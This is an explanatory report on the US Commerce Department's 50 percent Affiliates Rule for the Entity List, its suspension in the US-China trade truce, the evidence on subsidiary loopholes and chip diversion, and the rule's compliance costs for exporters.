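# The US 50 Percent Affiliates Rule for the Entity List and Its Suspension in the US-China Trade Truce

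## How the Entity List treated subsidiaries, and what the 50 percent rule changed

The Affiliates Rule, widely known as the 50 percent rule, is a US export regulation that applies the restrictions on a blacklisted foreign company to the foreign companies it owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods and of goods with both civilian and military uses, put the rule into effect on September 29, 2025, and suspended it 42 days later as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, BIS applies an older and narrower treatment of subsidiaries.

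### What a listing does

BIS has published the Entity List, the blacklist at the center of the rule, since February 1997. The list began as a warning about buyers who might pass goods to nuclear and other weapons programs, but the grounds for listing are now much wider. BIS can list a foreign company, university, government body or individual when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS restated that standard in the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025).

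A listing imposes a license requirement on items "subject to the EAR", according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last revised in November 2025). The EAR, or Export Administration Regulations, govern exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Anyone who wants to send such an item in a transaction where a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user must first get a license. For many listed parties, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. For others, it covers only some or all of the items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of more sensitive goods and technology. BIS most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so in practice many listed firms are nearly cut off from the items their listing covers. BIS does not prohibit buying from a listed firm.

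Formally, the End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. A vote in favor does not guarantee a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. An ownership rule does not address such cases, because it only extends restrictions from companies already on the list.

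### The legally distinct standard

Before the rule, a listing covered only the legal entity that BIS had named, including its branches and operating divisions, even if they traded under another name. It did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even if the listed company wholly owned it, unless the subsidiary had its own entry. This is the "legally distinct" standard, and Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) confirms that it applies again during the suspension.

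Separate incorporation never fully protected a subsidiary from the Entity List's restrictions. A company that acts as an agent, front or shell to get a listed firm goods it could not otherwise have is probably breaking the regulations even without the 50 percent rule, whether or not it is a subsidiary of that firm. BIS also encourages exporters who know they are selling to an affiliate of a listed firm to check that the goods will stay with the affiliate and that it is a separate legal entity.

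The second gap was geographic. In the rule's preamble, BIS gave the example of a Chinese company on the Entity List with a sales office in Malaysia that is not a separate company. Before the rule, the Chinese listing did not cover that office unless BIS had also listed the office or the exporter had information that the item was meant for the listed company in China. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide. The Affiliates Rule extended every listing to all foreign countries. K&L Gates' *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach of Entity List Export Controls* (2025) describes this as closing a different loophole from the one about subsidiaries.

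It is unclear whether the listed company's restrictions cover its Malaysian office today. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports finding the worldwide reach only in a compliance table in the preamble, and invites readers to point to it in the regulations themselves. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew the rule's changes to the EAR, but it is unclear how that affects a point BIS made only in a preamble. The FAQs that BIS reissued on the day the suspension began don't settle the question. They treat branches as part of the listed company, without mentioning country, and apply a listed party's restrictions "regardless of their location". An exporter that sells to such an office has good reason to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

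### The new test

The Affiliates Rule made ownership, rather than separate incorporation, the test for whether a company is covered. It applies to any foreign entity in which one or more listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. A 50-50 joint venture between a listed firm and an unlisted partner is therefore covered. The rule applies regardless of country, so a German subsidiary of a company listed under China is treated the same as a Chinese one.

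The rule applies automatically, without a vote on the affiliate, publication of its name, or a finding of specific facts about its conduct. Ownership is enough, on BIS's theory that an owned company is a likely channel for diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes goods to a restricted one. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* ranks the change among the most far-reaching that BIS had made to its regulations in years.

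If an affiliate's owners face different restrictions, the affiliate gets the strictest license requirement, the strictest review policy and the narrowest access to license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without a license) that apply to any of them. BIS gave a hypothetical example. Company A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes denial. Company B needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C, and B owns 15 percent. Together they own exactly 50 percent, so the rule covers C, and C takes A's terms. C would still take A's terms if the stakes were reversed, because the size of each owner's share matters only in determining whether the combined stake reaches 50 percent.

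Company C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule covers D as well, even though A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in it. The rule applies one tier at a time instead of multiplying stakes across tiers. Once a company reaches the 50 percent threshold at one tier, it counts as a restricted owner at the next, for the whole of its stake. If D in turn owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, at an economic interest of 12.5 percent.

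The same method can exclude companies in which A and B hold a larger interest. Suppose A and B together held 49 percent of C, and C owned all of D. Their economic interest in D would be 49 percent, almost double the figure in BIS's example, but the rule would cover neither C nor D.

License exceptions also follow the strictest-owner principle. BIS gives the example of JSC Integral, a listed company that is involved with the International Space Station and has one narrow exception. A company half owned by JSC Integral could use that exception, but would lose it if another of its listed owners lacked the exception.

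The rule covers companies owned by parties on three lists, and it adds together stakes held by parties on different lists. The first two are the Entity List and the Military End-User List, whose members need a license only for specified items. The third covers people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions programs for which BIS also requires licenses. BIS told exporters in 2024 that it treated this last group's subsidiaries as legally distinct, while the Treasury treated them as sanctioned. BIS left out the Unverified List, which names parties on which it could not complete a check, because a subsidiary may not share that problem. It also left out the list of people denied export privileges, because a separate procedure already deals with related companies.

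The widest effect may be on goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, some items made abroad with US technology are subject to the EAR when they are going to particular listed parties, which BIS marks with footnotes on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule also extends these footnotes to the affiliates it covers. In another BIS example, Company E holds 35 percent of Company G and has one footnote, and Company F holds 15 percent and has a different one. A foreign manufacturer selling to G would have to check its product against the criteria for both footnotes. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Institutes 50 Percent Ownership Rule for Listed Entities* points out that the size of the footnoted owner's share is irrelevant. Once listed owners together hold half of a company, a footnoted owner's product rule applies to that company even if the owner holds only 1 percent.

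### Where the test stops

A listed party's 49 percent stake in a company does not trigger the rule, even if it comes with control, according to FAQs that BIS issued while the rule was in force, as reported by ArentFox Schiff. But BIS treats a significant minority holding, or overlapping board members, as a warning sign that requires further checks, and it warned that these companies may later be listed themselves. If a second listed party held 1 percent, the total would reach 50 percent and trigger the rule.

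The rule covers companies that listed parties own, but not the parents of listed parties, according to the BIS guidance summarized in Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). BIS does advise the same caution with parents as with minority stakes. A sister company, which shares a parent with the listed firm, is also unrestricted unless listed parties own at least half of it, though BIS asks for extra care in its general FAQs when an exporter knows that goods are going to one. If the common parent is itself listed, the rule covers the sister as one of the parent's subsidiaries.

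BIS also lists some addresses, such as those of company-registration services that recur in diversion cases, and a license requirement applies to any business operating at one of them. If a company is located elsewhere but its owner is registered at a listed address, the 50 percent rule does not apply unless BIS has also listed the owner by name. BIS reasoned that many companies can have ties to the same registration office without posing the same risk.

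 (The mileage is a figure of speech and not BIS's: the agency wrote only that companies at a different address "may not present the same diversion risks".)

The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it also excludes US subsidiaries of listed firms. Sending controlled goods from such a subsidiary to its listed parent still requires a license.

A company outside the Affiliates Rule can still face other export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a different ownership test that BIS has since used for advanced chips. Since November 19, 2026, a license requirement has applied to advanced computing items for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies regardless of whether a company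 is blacklisted or how much of it listed parties own.

### What BIS took from the Treasury

BIS modeled its rule on one from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US economic sanctions. OFAC set its 50 percent threshold in February 2008, but for six years it informally advised that smaller stakes held by different sanctioned owners should not be added together, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) reversed that advice in August 2014. BIS copied the 2014 version's threshold, its inclusion of indirect stakes, its adding together of different owners' stakes, and much of the wording of its advice on minority holdings.

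OFAC's rule blocks a covered company's property, so Americans who hold any of it must freeze and report it, and they generally may not deal with the company without authorization. BIS's rule instead requires a license for items subject to the EAR. A US firm could still buy from a covered affiliate, and a bank could still wire it money, provided that no illegal export was connected to the payment. But BIS's rule reaches further in one way, because it applies to goods even after they leave the US. A Korean distributor reselling an American component to a covered affiliate needs a license even if no American takes part in the sale. Nixon Peabody's *BIS Issues Affiliates Rule* (2025) calls BIS's rule significantly broader because it also combines ownership stakes across lists and applies the strictest terms to the result.

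The two rules also rest on different reasoning. OFAC blocks property, and its threshold defines when a sanctioned owner has an interest in everything a company owns. BIS said its requirements focus on diversion and "are not focused on property." Half ownership is a less obvious measure of diversion risk, since a company can pass goods to a 30 percent shareholder just as easily. BIS's main argument for 50 percent was that exporters already screened for it under the sanctions rules and that a lower threshold would have cost them more. It invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

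### Exclusions and the temporary license

A covered affiliate had no entry of its own to remove, so to seek an exclusion it had to write to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and ask for a change to its owner's entry. The committee could exclude one named affiliate, or all the affiliates of a listed party, if it found no significant risk of diversion to the owner. Changing an entry requires a unanimous vote of the committee's agencies, even though the affiliate had been restricted without a vote. Under the existing procedure for such requests, BIS first conducts an internal review with no fixed length. The committee then has 30 days from receipt to decide, and its decision is final. BIS expected about 35 requests a year. It offered this route to affiliates of parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, but not to companies covered only through a sanctioned owner.

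For the first two months, BIS also provided a temporary general license, which companies could use without applying. One part allowed shipments to covered affiliates when the goods were going to or moving within two groups of countries, largely US allies and partners. The other part covered joint ventures between a covered affiliate and a partner from the United States or one of those countries, provided that listed parties did not own half or more of the partner. This part applied everywhere except destinations under US embargo or designated as supporters of terrorism. A European subsidiary of a listed Chinese company could therefore keep receiving goods, as could a factory in China that a listed firm owned jointly with a German manufacturer. The license did not cover a listed firm's wholly owned subsidiary in China. It also lifted only the new list-based requirement, so items that needed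 a license for another reason still needed one.

BIS gave two expiry dates for this permission, November 28, 2025, in the summary of dates at the head of the rule and December 1 in the binding regulatory text. The earlier date is exactly 60 days after the rule took effect, so it may be left over from a standard 60-day period. The discrepancy had no consequences because the suspension, which began on November 10, removed both the restrictions and the license.

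## Did the rule close the subsidiary loophole?

While the rule was in force, a listed company could no longer escape its restrictions by setting up a new foreign subsidiary and buying through it. How much this mattered depends on four claims: listed firms can buy through unlisted subsidiaries, they do so on a significant scale, BIS can't keep up by listing subsidiaries one at a time, and majority ownership is a good marker of which companies are likely to pass goods on. The legal gap existed, and BIS was slow to deal with companies that could use it. There is much less evidence on scale, and the rule would not have covered the largest case to come to light since, which was worth billions of dollars.

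The idea had support in Washington well before September 2025. In December 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged BIS to trace ownership among the firms it had listed, according to Asia Times. Landon Heid, President Trump's nominee to run export licensing at BIS, told the Senate in April 2025 that a 50 percent rule would be a "simple fix", according to Kharon (2025), a company that sells data on corporate ownership. Matthew Axelrod, BIS's former head of export enforcement, said officials had debated the idea internally for a while. *What a BIS 50% Rule Would Mean for Compliance* (Bacic, 2025) quotes him saying enforcement staff were frustrated at "how easy it can be" for a listed company to set up another subsidiary.

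BIS argued mostly from what could happen. It wrote in the Federal Register that the old standard "can enable diversionary schemes", and that listed firms may use new companies to deceive sellers into breaking the rules. It also complained that listing each new subsidiary took staff time and another published regulation, after which the listed firm could form another subsidiary.

### What the subsidiaries have done

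The best evidence that subsidiaries bought what their parents could not comes from Inspur, China's largest server maker. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023, but the law firm Fredrikson points out that its subsidiaries were not listed and stayed free to buy. BIS listed six of them two years later because, according to its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, "particularly by acquiring or attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items". The other cases lack such an official finding about purchases. BIS did not say how much the six had bought, or how much they had only tried to buy.

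Most of the other published cases show only that listed companies had unlisted subsidiaries they could have used to buy American goods. BIS listed the chip designer Shanghai Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries in October 2023. Two more Biren subsidiaries then appeared, and a year and a half later neither was on the list. One of them includes "technology import and export" in its description of its business. The AI developer Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary with $63 million in paid-in capital about five weeks after Zhipu was listed. Kharon, which found these three subsidiaries in corporate records, reports no purchase of American goods by any of them. Growing technology companies also have ordinary reasons to form subsidiaries.

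Shanghai Suochen is a more troubling example, though the problem is slightly different. BIS listed this maker of engineering software and one direct subsidiary in September 2025 for serving Chinese military customers. Kharon then found unlisted companies a tier further down. Suochen indirectly owns 55 percent of Ningbo Masijie, which bid in 2024 to supply the Chinese military with a "damage control module", probably for a naval vessel. It also owns 52 percent of Beijing Fudi Guangtong, which supplied the military with training equipment in 2022. Two other subsidiaries are in Britain and Hungary. The rule would have restricted all four automatically. But Kharon's concern about the two Chinese firms is their own customers, and BIS could have listed both on those grounds. The case includes no evidence that American products reached Suochen through them.

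The subsidiary of Geovis Technology comes closer to being a working channel for American goods. BIS listed Geovis in 2024 over its links to China's balloon program. Geovis owns 65 percent of the subsidiary, which is unlisted. According to Bacic, the subsidiary has sold services to Geovis and data systems to a military university listed since 2015. It is unknown whether any American goods moved along with the services.

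### How many companies?

Kharon counted "thousands" of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions when the Entity List had 3,396 parties. Most of the subsidiaries were in Russia and China, and almost none had appeared on a government list. Kharon made the count before BIS published the rule and included subsidiaries in the United States, which the final rule left out.

WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, produced a much larger figure. Using its ownership records as of October 18, 2025, it identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule affected, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the list. The claim of a fifteenfold expansion comes from these figures. However, the 20,000 include companies that have closed or lost their registration, and WireScreen gave no separate total for active ones. It did say that only about a third of listed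 companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so the rule would have added few or no working companies for the other two thirds.

A third count covers the telecoms and chip company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and its two versions don't quite agree. In July 2025 the news magazine The Wire China reported that the two firms together had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries that the rule could affect. After the rule came out, Berman and Chen wrote in the same magazine that Huawei alone had 131. Both figures come from WireScreen data. They are compatible only if SMIC had very few unlisted subsidiaries, and the July article describes five. The later article may have credited Huawei with the combined total, so around 130 for the pair is the safer figure.

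All three counts come from interested parties. Kharon and WireScreen sell the ownership screening that exporters would need under the rule, and The Wire China is WireScreen's sister company. More importantly, a count of subsidiaries doesn't measure diversion. SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries include two private schools, in Beijing and Shanghai, and each counts the same as a chip plant.

BIS expected the changes to the Entity List and the Military End-User List to bring in about 205 more license applications a year, far below 20,000. This doesn't show that trade with the affiliates was small, since a seller who expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying.

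### Listing subsidiaries one at a time

The claim that BIS can't keep up has better support. Since 2019 BIS has listed more than 140 Huawei subsidiaries, but many others remained unlisted in 2025. It listed SMIC and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and added two more in 2024. According to The Wire China, the unlisted subsidiaries included two that SMIC incorporated after the 2020 listing, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, and one that it incorporated days before, with $5 billion. These are among SMIC's largest subsidiaries.

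With the rule suspended, BIS is again listing subsidiaries by name. On November 23, 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it considers a diversion risk for advanced chips, and in the same filing it listed Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. If Megaspeed owns at least half of Speedmatrix, the Affiliates Rule would have covered Speedmatrix without its own entry, as it would any future subsidiary in which Megaspeed held at least half.

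Some subsidiaries are left off the list deliberately, though. Axelrod, who felt the frustration of enforcement staff, also gave the best argument against an automatic rule: the harm may come from goods going to only one division of a company. If a listing always covers the whole group, officials may hesitate to list anyone, and the list could end up shorter. Axelrod gave the example of a company with one dangerous unit and another on which the US Defense Department relies heavily. The old standard let BIS list only the dangerous unit. Under the rule, BIS could still exempt the other unit, but only if the agencies on its listing committee agreed unanimously.

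### What majority ownership misses

Inspur is the strongest case for the rule, but it may also show the rule's main weakness. BIS described all six companies it listed by name in 2025 as subsidiaries of Inspur Group. One of them, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, and Inspur Group owns only about a third of it, according to a news report reposted by the blog Law in Action. The report is an imperfect source, because it wrongly puts another Inspur company on the blacklist. But if the ownership figure is right, a 50 percent rule in force in 2023 would have missed Inspur Electronic unless other listed parties held enough of the remaining shares to bring the total to 50 percent.

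UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking, is even closer to the 50 percent threshold. SMIC owns 49.5 percent. Another large shareholder is the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, in which a listed investor, Wise Road Capital, has 12.6 percent. Before BIS published its method, The Wire China multiplied Wise Road's stake in Unigroup by Unigroup's stake in UNIC and put UNIC's total listed ownership at 55.7 percent. Under BIS's tier-by-tier method, Unigroup's stake doesn't count because, on these figures, listed parties don't own half of Unigroup. UNIC's listed ownership therefore stays at 49.5 percent, outside the rule.

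Jimmy Goodrich, a China technology specialist at the University of California, thinks many companies could deliberately get under the 50 percent threshold. He told Berman and Chen that a 1 percent stake can give control in practice, so the rule leaves Chinese firms room to "quickly restructure themselves and dodge these rules". One listed individual seems to have acted quickly. Kharon found that several companies had been transferred to family members and associates, one of them shortly after BIS announced the rule.

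A spin-off can have the same effect without anyone hiding a stake. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which BIS listed in 2022, is China's leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. In February 2025 SMEE spun off a new company, AMIES, which now has full or shared rights to several thousand of its patents. Kharon found that the two companies share minority owners, board members and state-owned parents further up the ownership chain. Starting in December 2025, a month after the suspension began, SMEE sold AMIES two wholly owned subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule would have covered both while SMEE owned them. If the rule returns, it will not cover them as long as listed parties hold less than half of AMIES. The spin-off made buying American goods easier, though Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology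 cautions that it may have had legitimate business reasons.

Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand in 2020 left Honor with no apparent owner on the Entity List. The buyer was a consortium that included the Chinese government, and BIS has never listed Honor, according to Egypt Independent. A congressional report treated the sale as an example of restructuring "potentially to circumvent" US restrictions. It may equally have been a real divestment, which would be a desirable way for a blacklisted company to handle a consumer business, and an ownership test can't determine which it was.

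The rule also doesn't cover companies tied to a listed firm only through people. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019, and former Sugon executives founded the server maker Nettrix that same year. Six months later, Nettrix was one of China's largest makers of AI servers and was doing business with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware. Asia Times reported that Sugon told investors it had no shareholding in Nettrix, only business relations. If so, the Affiliates Rule would never have applied to Nettrix. BIS eventually listed Nettrix by name in March 2025, finding that it had provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capacity. Another server company, Changkuai, has applied for patents under three names that also appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix, The Wire China found.

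The largest gap by value was Aivres, Inspur's American unit in California. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the unit changed its name after the 2023 listing and kept the same offices and staff. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Asia Times reported that the computers served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and the Wall Street Journal had earlier found that some went on to China. Nvidia said it does not support diversion and sells to partners that help it comply with US export rules.

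Accounts of who owns Aivres conflict. Asia Times reports that Inspur holds a 33 percent stake, which is below the threshold. Law in Action reports that Inspur Electronic owns all of Aivres and that the one-third stake is in Inspur Electronic itself. The Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it, because Aivres is American and the rule applies only to foreign companies. BIS can't list Aivres by name either, since the Entity List is for foreign parties. Aivres would need a license to ship controlled goods to Inspur, but its known buyers in Southeast Asia were other companies. According to PC Gamer, lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that this arrangement fit within US restrictions. RiCloud AI, another California buyer of Nvidia's advanced chips, also belongs to a Chinese company, based in Shenzhen, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a summary of a CBS News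 investigation. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its owner of violations.

Smuggling does not require a corporate link to a listed company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, a tiny fraction of what Aivres exported, though smuggling is harder to count. Some buyers are already on the Entity List, and a rule about subsidiaries could not strengthen their listings. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) covers one such buyer.

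BIS can still list companies below the threshold by name, and it had asked for comments on a lower threshold. Its warning about minority stakes could also prevent a fair number of sales, because cautious exporters may refuse doubtful customers they could lawfully supply. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security expected a "chilling effect that could be substantial". Individual listing is a weaker answer because it is slow, which was BIS's main reason for wanting an automatic rule. A lower threshold would cover UNIC and perhaps Inspur Electronic, but not Aivres or, if Sugon's account is right, Nettrix.

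### AI chips and chipmaking tools

The rule adds least to controls on the items that seem to matter most, the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, because these already need a license for China whoever the buyer is. When the buyer is a listed company's subsidiary in China, the rule mainly changes how BIS reviews the application. BIS applies the listed owner's review policy, which is often a presumption of denial.

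The rule has a bigger effect on goods and software below that level. Ordinary servers, older chips, spare parts, software and less advanced chipmaking equipment can often go to an unlisted Chinese company without a license. Under the rule, exporters would need a license to send a listed firm's majority-owned subsidiary anything its parent's entry covers. SMIC's large unlisted subsidiaries are the obvious example, because much of what a chip plant buys is not cutting-edge. The foreign direct product rules would extend the requirement to some equipment and chips made outside the United States.

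The Affiliates Rule's benefit in controlling AI chip sales to subsidiaries outside China depended on how clearly BIS enforced its other rules. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that sellers of advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is. The law had been unclear since the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. Tom's Hardware reported claims that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime. The Affiliates Rule would have given BIS a separate ground for stopping such sales to subsidiaries of listed firms. It could not have stopped sales to subsidiaries of Alibaba or ByteDance unless listed parties owned at least half of those subsidiaries.

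### Asking where the parent is

The remote access rule that took effect in November 2026 is based on headquarters location instead of an ownership percentage. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on computers in another country. The rule aims to stop firms from getting around existing controls this way, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries.

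"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites, because BIS adds together linked data centers that run as one. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a license.

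This reaches much of what the Affiliates Rule misses. A Chinese company can quickly cut a listed firm's stake to 49 percent, but its headquarters will still be in China. ByteDance and Alibaba count as Chinese customers without BIS having to list either. The same regulation also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. Aivres's exports to Malaysia would now be subject to that requirement, regardless of who owns Aivres.

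The new rule is far narrower in other respects. It covers advanced computing items and related software and technology, so it doesn't restrict the machine tools, electronic parts or engineering software that a listed company's subsidiary might want. The data-center restriction also depends on what the exporter knows, and finding a customer's real parent can be as hard as adding up its shareholders' stakes. C4ADS uses Megaspeed as its example of opaque corporate ownership, and BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List by name four days after the new rule took effect.

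## What the rule required of exporters, and what it cost

Before the rule, an exporter could usually tell whether the Entity List applied to a foreign customer by looking up the customer's name. Under the rule, the exporter also had to find out who owned the customer, and who owned those owners. BIS estimated the extra paperwork at about 645 hours a year for everyone affected combined, but that figure leaves out most of the work. Trade groups complained about the burden but gave few figures of their own.

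### One sale, from screening to shipment

Suppose an Ohio company wants to sell pressure sensors that normally need no license to a factory in Suzhou that is not on any list. The exporter starts, as before, by screening the names of everyone in the transaction. Many companies use the Consolidated Screening List, a free database of the US government's restricted-party lists. The database holds only names the government has published, and BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that under the rule it would no longer show every company subject to Entity List restrictions.

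The exporter then has to trace the factory's owners. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that nobody could comply without following the chain of ownership up to the ultimate beneficial owners. Suppose a listed company holds 30 percent of the factory and an unlisted investment firm holds 25 percent. If a listed university owns half of the investment firm, the firm's whole 25 percent counts. The total is then 55 percent, so the sale needs a license if the owners' listings cover the sensors.

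That sum is easy to get wrong. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies doing business in China, worked through a very similar case in its comment to BIS. It multiplied the stakes down the chain, got 42.5 percent, and wrongly concluded that the customer would be outside the rule, even though BIS had published an example of how ownership passes from one tier to the next.

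Red Flag 29, one of the warning signs in BIS's guidance to exporters, applied when an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of a factory it wanted to supply but couldn't find out how much. The exporter then had to establish the percentage or, failing that, get any license that a sale to the listed owner would need, unless a license exception was available. If nobody could document the size of the stake, a 5 percent shareholder could therefore hold up a sale as effectively as a 95 percent one.

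The license application had to name the listed owners, describe the exporter's research and explain why that research had not established what percentage they owned. If BIS could establish that listed parties owned less than half of the customer, it would return the application, saying that no license was needed. Whatever the outcome, the exporter had to keep records of the transaction, normally for five years.

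### Why ignorance was a poor defense

Red Flag 29 applied only to an exporter with "knowledge" of a listed owner. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025) notes that this includes awareness of a high probability that there is one. On its own, the duty might have given companies a reason not to check ownership. BIS dealt with this by making exporters strictly liable. An exporter that shipped to a covered affiliate without a license was liable even if it did not know who owned the affiliate, and BIS considered its knowledge only when calculating the penalty.

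The US-China Business Council disputed the legal basis for strict liability. It pointed out that one of the general prohibitions in the EAR forbids "knowingly" making certain exports to restricted users, and that BIS had put the words "strict liability" in the rule's preamble and FAQs instead of the regulations. The mismatch is real, but an exporter who relied on it would have taken a large risk, since BIS had said plainly how it read its own rules.

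Ownership can also change between shipments. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), an association of American businesses that trade abroad, said a cautious company would have to screen its customers again before every shipment. BIS did not set an interval for repeat checks. The US-China Business Council wanted companies to be able to rely on a completed check for 365 days unless credible new information turned up.

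### What BIS counted

BIS expected 245 more license applications a year. At 29.4 minutes each, they come to about 120 hours. It also expected 35 more requests for exclusion, which it calls appeals, at 15 hours each, or 525 hours. Together that makes 645 hours. (BIS's own breakdown gives 250 applications in the first year, which would add about two and a half hours.)

More than four fifths of the total is for appeals, which the covered affiliates would file themselves. Exporters together account for the remaining 120 hours a year. The 29.4 minutes is BIS's standard figure for its general application form, and BIS did not raise it for applications that had to describe the customer's ownership. BIS also did not count the time spent checking customers who turned out to need no license, which would probably be most of them.

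BIS said that companies might need more time and resources than they did for a simple name check, but it did not estimate how much more. It classed the rule as not "significant" under the executive order on reviewing regulations. It did not analyze the effect on small businesses, and the law did not require it to do so for this rule.

The US-China Business Council reported that data companies were charging "substantial six-figure fees" for ownership screening, the clearest cost figure from industry. Even at $500 an hour, the 120 hours BIS allowed for all exporters combined would cost $60,000, less than one such fee.

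The National Foreign Trade Council called BIS's forecast of applications a "substantial under-estimate" because companies that couldn't confirm a customer's ownership would apply to be safe. That is plausible, but the US-China Business Council said its members were already pausing or ending a wide range of business relationships. If companies were doing that instead of applying, BIS's forecast could have been accurate but left out the main cost, lost sales.

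Nobody has measured those lost sales. The US-China Business Council published a member survey in July 2025, before the rule existed, that asked about export controls in general. Because of those controls, 56 percent of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors, and 49 percent to other foreign firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said its members had license applications worth billions of dollars waiting at BIS. That backlog also predated the rule, though more applications would have made it worse.

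### What the trade groups wanted

BIS received 29 comments on the rule. Some came from trade associations representing companies that would have had to pay for compliance, so those comments are better evidence of practical difficulties than of whether the rule was worth having.

Their most common request was for the government to identify the affiliates itself. The National Foreign Trade Council wanted BIS to publish an "Affiliates Watchlist". The US-China Business Council asked for a dataset that screening companies could build into their products, and the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wanted BIS to make official determinations. This would have helped small exporters most. But a published list would go out of date as companies changed hands, and compiling it would give BIS back much of the work it was trying to avoid. BIS had said only that it might give guidance on particular companies,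 as OFAC does.

The chip association also asked for a delay of at least 60 days. The National Foreign Trade Council and the US-China Business Council each asked for 120 days, backdated to September 29, and for a year's relief from enforcement. The US-China Business Council limited its request for relief to Red Flag 29 and to companies that had done proper checks. The council also proposed a permanent safe harbor for exporters that had obtained official registry records, a report from a reputable data company and a sworn statement from the customer, and had found nothing to contradict them.

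Several requests concerned competition from allied countries, where companies could often sell similar goods to the same customers without a license. The National Foreign Trade Council wanted BIS to keep renewing the temporary general license until allies agreed not to undercut American sellers. The US-China Business Council wanted low-risk business covered by a renewable license that would end country by country as allies adopted similar rules. Concern about this competition was greatest for low-technology goods, which the chip association expected to make up most of what the rule newly restricted.

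The US-China Business Council also asked for an exemption for civilian hospitals. It said some Chinese hospitals with military designations might count as affiliates of listed institutions, and that critical medical supplies were already delayed. It did not name a hospital or say how many were affected. Uncertainty about who owned a hospital could well have held up such shipments, but a military designation alone would not have brought a hospital under the rule.

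The National Foreign Trade Council opposed a threshold below 50 percent. The US-China Business Council came closest to requesting a stricter rule. It suggested covering a company only if one listed party owned half of it or otherwise controlled it. That would exempt a joint venture in which two unrelated listed firms each held 30 percent, but it would cover a company that a listed firm controlled with 49 percent. The test would also be harder for exporters to apply, because shareholder agreements are less likely to be public than shareholdings.

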